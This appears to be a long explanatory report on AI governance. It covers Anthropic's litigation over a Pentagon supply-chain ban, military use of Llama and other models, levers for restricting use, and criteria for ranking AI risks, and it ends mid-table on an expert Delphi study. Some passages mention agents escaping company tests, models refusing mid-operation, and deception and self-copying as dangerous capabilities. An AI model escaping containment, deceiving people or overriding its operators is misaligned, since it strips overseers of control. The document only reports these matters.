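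The government's case had weakened by then. Lawfare summarised its argument as distrust of Anthropic and fear that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it had kept working with Anthropic on the company's restricted Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties on one that criticised it.

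The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. They could point to earlier refusals, as when Claude turned down some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused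 to cooperate during an operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike.

The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wants. Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

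The two rulings are mostly compatible, because they apply different laws and the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but they conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the appeals court relied on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company until it refused the clause. This is good evidence that the refusal triggered the ban.

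It does not explain why Hegseth's announcement also covered business unrelated to the military. Lin's finding of retaliation seems stronger on that point. The Justice Department later retreated from the broader ban, telling the California court that the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

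Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. Contractors have to remove it only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

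On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in early December. Morse expects the full court to grant it because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

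### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. According to TechNode Global, OpenAI also gave assurances that the models will run in the cloud with the company's safety software and that the Pentagon will not use them for mass surveillance of Americans.

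These limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but OpenAI's weapons limit depends on existing law and policy, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. That may be too harsh, because a company that runs the model itself has a chance of noticing misuse, which Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. But this advantage is useful only if OpenAI would cut off the Pentagon in a dispute, and after the ban on Anthropic, every supplier knows that it could be banned too.

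In July 2025, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements the same size as Anthropic's. Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, and its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December. Hegseth's January order applies to any new contract with either company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of those suppliers' staff evidently shared them, since employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

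### Llama in Chinese and American hands

Meta had even less control over the military use of Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had built ChatBIT, a model to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions, by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters also found a paper from a state-owned aircraft maker on using Llama 2 in electronic warfare research.

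Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. There was no evidence that the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and 100,000 records is very little training data. The case is therefore good evidence that the licence failed, but weak evidence that Llama made the PLA more capable.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to the same terms, and it later extended this permission to several allied countries and NATO. Scale AI introduced Defense Llama on the day of the first announcement. Its advertising showed the model recommending bombs for an attack on a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless.

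Lockheed Martin, one of the contractors Meta named, had good reason to wait for permission. A company that breaks a licence can be sued in an American court and may have to explain to the Pentagon why it delivered software it had no right to use. Meta could not easily enforce its licence against the PLA. It would first have to discover the use, and in this case outsiders learned of it only because the researchers published their work. Chinese courts are unlikely to rule against the army, and foreign states are largely immune from lawsuits in American ones. An army that already has the weights also needs nothing more from Meta. The prohibition therefore mainly restrained the armed forces of the United States and its allies, which may be partly why Meta lifted it for them.

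Many newer open-weight models have no such prohibition. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 permits almost any use, including military use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders increasingly mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used them. Wired reported a month later that American military contractors were trying OpenAI's gpt-oss on computers with no internet connection. Some found it weaker than rival models, but an army may prefer a somewhat weaker model for secret work if it fully controls that model.

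### Who can restrict military use

There are six ways to restrict what an army does with a general-purpose model, but most of them apply to only some of the routes through which the army can get one.

| Lever | Who holds it | Where it works | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or licence terms | The company | Buyers and contractors that a court can reach | A renegotiated contract, a less demanding supplier, or a user beyond the courts |
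| Monitoring and cutting off access | Whoever runs the servers | Models on the company's or a partner's servers | Moving the model to a military network, or releasing the weights |
| Refusals built in by training | The company | All routes at first | Fine-tuning by someone with the weights, or a special military version |
| Export controls | The exporting government | Foreign customers of hosted models, and buyers of chips | Publication of the weights, smuggling, or a model from another country |
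| Procurement rules | The buying government | Its own suppliers | A new order from the same government |
| Law | Legislatures, or states that sign a treaty | All routes within its territory or membership | Repeal, military exemptions, or a refusal to join |

The company holds the first and third levers, and often the second. All three weaken when a model moves from the company's own servers to a classified network or is released for public download. The company can always refuse to supply the next version, but this has little effect on an operation already under way.

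Export controls have a similar weakness. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Chip controls can still hinder a foreign army that wants to run a very large downloaded model, but they would hardly affect one that uses a model of ChatBIT's size, which can run on a single good graphics card.

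Procurement rules are powerful because the government is a large customer, but they can weaken restrictions as easily as strengthen them. Hegseth's January order used procurement rules to remove limits that companies had set. TechNode Global cites a Reuters report on draft American guidelines that would go further, requiring AI suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence for all legal purposes, so that a supplier could not later withdraw its permission, however the government used the model.

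Law is the only control that binds an army regardless of which model it uses. It is also the hardest to establish, because the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems and the Geneva talks can't adopt rules without the agreement of Russia and the United States.

### Should a company limit what a democracy's army does?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Congress and the courts can restrain a defence secretary, but the public has no such means of correcting a company's policy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses, the armed forces can't be sure the system will work when they need it.

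Suppliers have made decisions during wars about how armed forces may use their products. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. It is strange that a businessman could make that decision, whether or not it was right. An army with twenty suppliers might also have to follow twenty different lists of forbidden uses, and a new owner could change a supplier's list.

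Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something is not commanding anyone. The Pentagon was free to buy from a competitor and did so immediately. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, so its limit on autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning that a vehicle is unsafe above a certain speed. "All lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because government lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful, and the law may not specifically address a new technology. American agencies, for instance, can buy location data from brokers without the warrant they would need to demand it from a phone company, and AI could combine such data on millions of people.

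The two limits deserve separate answers because the one on autonomous weapons rests largely on a factual claim about reliability, which the Pentagon can test. The Pentagon already evaluates each new version of Claude before using it, without Anthropic's involvement. If the tests showed that a later model was reliable enough, most of Anthropic's stated reason for the limit would disappear, but if they showed that it wasn't, the Pentagon would have good reason to adopt the limit itself.

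The limit on surveillance is a judgement about what kind of power a government should have over its citizens. In a democracy the legislature should make that judgement, and a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law because it can't bind anyone else. But Congress has not decided, and it seems wrong to require a company to help with mass surveillance in the meantime just because no statute forbids it.

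How a company restricts use matters as much as what it restricts. The Pentagon can plan around a short list of forbidden uses agreed in advance, and buy other software for them, but it can't easily plan around a supplier that decides case by case. This is why Michael's account of the phone calls is the most serious charge against Anthropic. Anthropic says it never tried to restrict operations ad hoc, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

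On balance, a company should be free to refuse certain uses in advance, and a government should be free to buy from another supplier. The case for also punishing the company is weak. When the appeals court declined to suspend the ban in April, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the Pentagon during a war. That comparison leaves out the effect on other suppliers, who may now accept a clause they consider unsafe rather than risk the same treatment.

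### How a rule for one category moves risk to another

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to analyse the movements of millions of its country's citizens. Anthropic's policy forbids this, so the agency asks a second company. If every company with a leading hosted model refuses, the agency can run a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own servers, beyond the reach of any company's usage policy. The refusals delay the project and may make it less capable, but they also move it to where outsiders are least likely to notice it. A law against the surveillance would apply whichever model the agency used.

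Military procurement can also weaken safeguards on commercial AI. National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reading of the 2018 act would let the government designate a software provider merely because it can cut off access when a customer doesn't pay. Regulators and safety researchers want AI companies to have this ability, along with monitoring and trained refusals. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to offer a version without these safeguards. Few companies can afford to develop two entirely separate models, so military preferences may influence the civilian product too.

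Restrictions on open-weight releases would also shift risk. If American companies stopped publishing weights, allied armies and their contractors would probably rely more on hosted models. That would make monitoring easier but give a few companies more power over these users. The PLA would lose little, because it could keep its copies of Llama and use DeepSeek's newer models.

Any estimate of a rule's effect therefore has to include what users will do instead. A limit on Claude may seem to reduce military risk a lot if we count only Claude, but very little if we count all the models an army could use. This is also a reason to prefer rules about a particular use, such as mass surveillance or attacks without human approval, over rules about one company or one form of release, at least where users can easily switch.

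## Whether concern about one risk crowds out the others

People who think a risk is neglected often blame concern about some other risk. Their argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers, researchers, funders and the public have limited attention.
2. One risk gets more than its share of it.
3. That attention would otherwise go to a more serious risk.
4. The first risk should therefore get less.

Steps 2 and 3 both require some estimate of harm, since nobody can identify a fair share or a more serious risk without one. Step 3 also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a count of articles or grants can't show.

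### Who makes the argument

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that a fixation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden an existing danger of military AI, the use of commercial models for surveillance and for finding targets. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

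Defenders of open-weight models say fear of AI protects large companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle start-ups, and that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says Meta, with its open models, is the competitor with the most to lose.

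Critics of the AI safety summits say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In June 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the mostly hypothetical issues that influential international initiatives discuss. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers.

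Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this last version and find little support for it. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better. They also say it draws legislators towards hypothetical dangers, but in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer, though anyone can check these examples. He and his co-authors concede that some measures compete. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

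### Experiments on public concern

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the answers. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

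Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and could easily be due to chance. A slight distracting effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

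No other team appears to have replicated the experiments. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the study's findings by treating them as proof that the claim of distraction is false.

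People can worry about every risk at once, but legislative time and funding are limited. Participants in the experiments rated each risk separately, so they could give them all high scores, whereas a committee chair who spends an afternoon on one risk can't spend it on another. Participants also answered after reading a few headlines, while political agendas form over years of lobbying and news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. The experiments also contrasted extinction with harms such as bias and job losses, so they provide little evidence about the arguments over military AI and open-weight models.

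### Legislators, newsrooms and funders

Attention is clearly limited in hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) counts 15 hours of testimony from 21 people in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Time spent on one risk usually reduced the time left for the others.

The time that lawmakers spend on AI can grow. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and found that talk of AI and talk of its effects on work both increased. Speeches that linked AI with work were still below 1% of the total in 2026, so attention to AI could grow a great deal at the expense of other subjects. When politicians proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55% of the mentions concerned investment and adoption, 22% regulation or restriction,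 and only 2% compensation for workers. The study did not measure talk of extinction, but it suggests that worries about AI and jobs compete with enthusiasm for AI at least as much as with other worries.

In the United States, too, official reports have been enthusiastic about AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 published reports by state committees on AI and found that they emphasised benefits over risks. None discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals, although 48% of the research literature used for comparison did. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) found that long-term dangers, such as the concentration of power over AI, were less visible in 35 African government speeches and statements. In these places, talk of catastrophe has not pushed present harms off the agenda.

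Existential risk does not dominate news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract AI's negative effects from English-language articles published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Societal risks made up 50.9% of the North American total and existential risks 6.7%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found little coverage of safety failures in AI systems. These shares don't account for prominence, and a front-page warning of extinction may influence a minister more than ten short items about biased software. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that nearer harms such as job losses raise more concern.

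The critics' best evidence of crowding out is funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, and argues that this much interest needs an equally strong argument to support it. Work on present harms seems to receive less money. Ten American foundations promised it more than $200 million in November 2023, far less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026.

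A smaller share of funding can still be more money. Suppose funding for catastrophic risks rises from $10 million to $100 million while funding for present harms rises from $10 million to $20 million. The share for present harms falls from a half to a sixth, although the amount doubles. Concern about catastrophe would have crowded out present harms only if they would have received more than $20 million without it. Research has followed a similar course. In Silva's count, ethics papers roughly kept their share while safety papers multiplied.

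### Weapons of mass destruction and military targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues have a stronger case than most because they point to a particular rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The thresholds reflected a fear that larger models might help people build weapons of mass destruction. Almost no model exceeded them when Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, and a small model that an army fine-tunes to find targets might never do so.

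Khlaaf and colleagues also describe how ordinary commercial models could contribute to targeting. Developers train these models on personal data, some of it scraped from the web or bought from brokers. An army could use the information a model holds about people and their activities to help draw up target lists, and an adversary can sometimes extract training data by querying the model. They therefore want developers to keep personal data out of training, and suggest that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

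They acknowledge that their main examples of harm, the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender, are not general-purpose models. The Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks has since made their concern more pressing. But they go too far when they argue that debates about releasing weights are futile because attackers can extract a model's parameters. One of the attacks they cite recovered only part of a model, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone the whole model.

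The weakest part of this argument is the claim that concern about biological weapons drew attention away from military AI. The Biden White House also issued guidance on national security uses of AI in 2024. The EU and the Council of Europe left military use out of their AI rules largely for constitutional reasons, so neither would have regulated targeting software even if nobody had worried about biological weapons. The Bletchley summit is a more plausible example, since its organisers had to choose a few topics, but Britain's wish to include China was reason enough to avoid military AI.

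### Safety standards for military systems

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) also accuse AI companies and safety organisations of weakening the standards armed forces use to judge whether a system is safe.

In older fields such as nuclear power, elected representatives and regulators first decide how much risk society will accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific environment. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed, from 1–10% of the time at the lowest level to 0.001–0.01% at the highest. AI companies have adopted the term "safety case", but Khlaaf and West object that the claims behind it are often vague, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". They make the same objection to general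 benchmarks, since a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can translate an intercepted phone call from Arabic, a task for which Israeli forces have used such models.

They are largely right about testing. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, and targeting software deserves at least as much care. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, as Israeli officers said, it would barely reach the lowest level of the scale, which engineers designed for safety equipment rather than lists of people.

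Khlaaf and West's account of the cause is less convincing. They say that "AI safety" proponents have used extinction and a race with China to justify hasty military adoption. Some proponents have argued for an American lead over China, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in an article that Khlaaf and West cite. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to hurry, and there is no sign that fear of extinction led Defense Secretary Hegseth to cut the teams that prevent civilian harm. Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous warfare also counts against the claim. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare military programmes that adopted AI companies' methods with similar programmes that did not, and see which dropped conventional safety tests.

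### When concern spreads

Worry about one AI risk can also draw attention to others. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, lawmakers raised subjects from chatbots that handle sensitive government data to AI-generated pornography of real people, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). One feared that a model might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action. Another brought up the use of AI in the war with Iran, Newsday reported. Members of both parties proposed AI policies after agents escaped from company tests that summer, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). In an August letter, members of Congress named both security risks and job losses, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar,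 2026). They also complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond", so wider concern had not yet produced much law.

Some tools also apply to several categories of risk. Britain's AI Security Institute tests hosted and open-weight models on the same simulated networks, and a common form for incident reports can record both who used a system and how its developer released it. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that limited time and money are a reason for people who study near and distant risks to work together.

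Sharing has limits, however, because a hacking test can't show whether targeting software distinguishes a bus from a lorry, and company incident reports won't cover classified systems. Work on different risks also competes for skilled people wherever they are scarce. A government with ten people who can test models may have to choose between testing a new open release and testing an army's new system, however worried the public is about both.

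### Arguments from motive

The case against large AI companies often rests on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or regulators that should restrain it. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major American airline in 40 years. President Trump asked in September 2026 when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

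Amodei's proposals are a good test of such arguments. The second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on November 30, 2026, sets out five principles for American legislation. According to Hot Air's summary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the model, and the government could block it if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

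Hot Air replies that people tied to Anthropic would control the evaluation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a similar charge against Amodei's first essay. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

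Sacks has a point, and Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Sacks also suggests that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, but this could conflict with the antitrust law that he doesn't want to suspend.

The critics do show who might benefit. An audit takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Anthropic's. The American Conservative reports that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Open-weight developers could suffer most from a law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release.

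None of this shows how dangerous AI is. A selfish motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%. If Anthropic would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. If Anthropic is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 18%.

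Sacks said in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He objected that Anthropic exaggerated these risks. That is a disagreement about evidence, so information about Anthropic's shareholders can't settle it.

Price suggests that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of risks, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. By that rule, Amodei's financial interest matters a good deal when only Anthropic can see the evidence. It matters much less for the intrusion at Hugging Face, which METR investigated, or for tests that a government institute ran itself.

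Arguments about regulatory capture are most useful for improving the rules. The government could choose and pay the evaluators, exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier, and keep developers liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic would then gain less from regulation, and its support for the rules would be better evidence that it believes its warnings.

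## Criteria for ranking the risks, and what experts rank highest

Deciding which risk deserves effort first requires a criterion, not just knowledge of who gains from a warning. People often apply a criterion without naming it. Someone may put open-weight models first because nobody can recall them once they are released, while someone else puts military AI first because civilians are already dying. They could agree on every fact and still rank the risks differently. Most arguments about priorities rely on one of six criteria.

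### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability (p) of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity (s), added up over the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose a faulty product is certain to kill 1,000 people, while a new kind of attack has a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths for the product and 10,000 for the attack, so the attack ranks higher even though it will probably never happen.

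The main weakness is that the ranking can depend on a number nobody can measure. If the chance of the attack is really 0.005%, its expected harm is only 500 deaths, and the product ranks higher. Such an attack has never happened, so we can't use past records to work out which figure is right. The formula also needs a common unit for deaths, money and lost rights.

The international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. This rule is a reasonable starting point, but it puts the most effort into the largest problem even if that effort can do little to reduce it.

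### Harm averted per unit of effort

A better question for someone with a budget is how much harm an extra dollar would prevent. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, often divide the answer into scale, tractability and neglectedness:

harm averted per extra dollar = (harm averted per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

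Suppose two problems each cause 10,000 deaths, and 10% more funding for either would prevent 1% of its deaths. One receives $1 billion a year and the other $10 million. An extra $1 million would save one life if spent on the well-funded problem and 100 if spent on the neglected one.

Tractability is usually a guess, which weakens this approach. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it. For example, more diplomats in Geneva would probably not change Russia's position on autonomous weapons. Neglectedness is also hard to establish by counting documents or papers.

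### Irreversibility and precaution

Nobody can recall released weights, but a government can usually lift a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, so there is a good case for giving extra weight to harm that nobody can undo. The strictest version of this idea, which decision theorists call minimax, ignores probability altogether. It compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

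choose the action a with the smallest value of max loss(a)

Precautions have worst cases too. A ban on open weights might prevent an engineered pandemic, or it might leave two or three companies in permanent control of a technology that everyone depends on. Minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, compares these disasters without regard to which is more likely. A milder rule weighs harms by their probability and gives extra weight to irreversible ones. It tends to favour delays and staged releases over permanent bans, because a government can end a delay once it knows more.

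### Strength of evidence

Some people would rather rank risks by what is already documented. A simple way to do this is to discount each estimate by how well the evidence supports it:

credited harm = c × estimated harm, where c runs from 0 (pure speculation) to 1 (well measured)

Ranking risks by documented harm guards against alarming stories with little evidence. Its main weakness is that it favours harm that is easy to record over targeting errors that are kept secret and disasters that haven't happened yet.

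AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The choice between acting now and studying a danger first can depend on how much harm the danger would cause during the study. Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs $100 million, there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and a one-year study would settle the question. If a real danger would cause $4 billion of harm during that year, waiting costs $205 million on average, made up of $200 million in expected harm and $5 million for the 5% chance of having to buy the safeguard anyway. Acting now is therefore cheaper. If the danger would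 cause only $1 billion of harm in the year, waiting is cheaper, at $55 million on average.

When evidence is weak, whether to act or wait depends on how much harm could occur before better evidence arrives and how burdensome the safeguard would be. The choice is easiest for measures that produce evidence themselves, such as incident reporting and independent tests, because they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

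### Who can act, and who should

Each organisation needs its own list of priorities, based partly on what it is responsible for. A health ministry, for example, can't repair an army's targeting software, even if the software kills many people. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (having the skills and resources to address a risk), obligation (being the one who should lead) and causal influence (contributing to the harm).

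This criterion doesn't measure how large a risk is. Its main weakness is that when many organisations share responsibility for a risk, each can say that another should deal with it, and nobody may end up working on it.

The experts in the study assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable. But one expert compared developers to knife makers, who don't answer for knife crimes, and another thought regulators were no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes. Part of this disagreement is probably about what "responsibility" means, because the study asked for a single rating that combined three kinds of it.

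### Justice toward those exposed

Expected harm treats every victim alike. A criterion based on justice gives more weight (w) to harm (h) that falls on people who are already badly off, gain nothing from the technology or had no say in its use:

weighted harm = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + …

People whose loan applications a faulty model rejects have little say in the bank's decision to use it. Civilians in a foreign war have even less say over an army's use of AI, because they can't vote out the government that commands the army and can rarely sue it.

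Weighting some lives more than others has a weakness, because nobody agrees on the weights and large ones can lead a government to save fewer people. If a foreign civilian counts three times as much as an app user at home, saving 40 foreign civilians counts for more than saving 100 users.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. A large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider its effects on different groups. The survey did not include a question about what they would give up to have regulators do this.

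### The Delphi study

All six criteria need estimates, and for many AI risks expert judgement is almost the only basis for them. Saeri and colleagues collected such judgements with a Delphi study, a survey conducted in several anonymous rounds. Participants give their answers and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers. This should remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, but not real ones.

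The 272 experts came from 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The results appeared in June 2026.

The 24 risks range from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and most are hazards. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

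A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by late 2030. With mitigation, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and every risk at least a 5% chance.

The table lists four of the five risks the experts rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

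| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 10 points |
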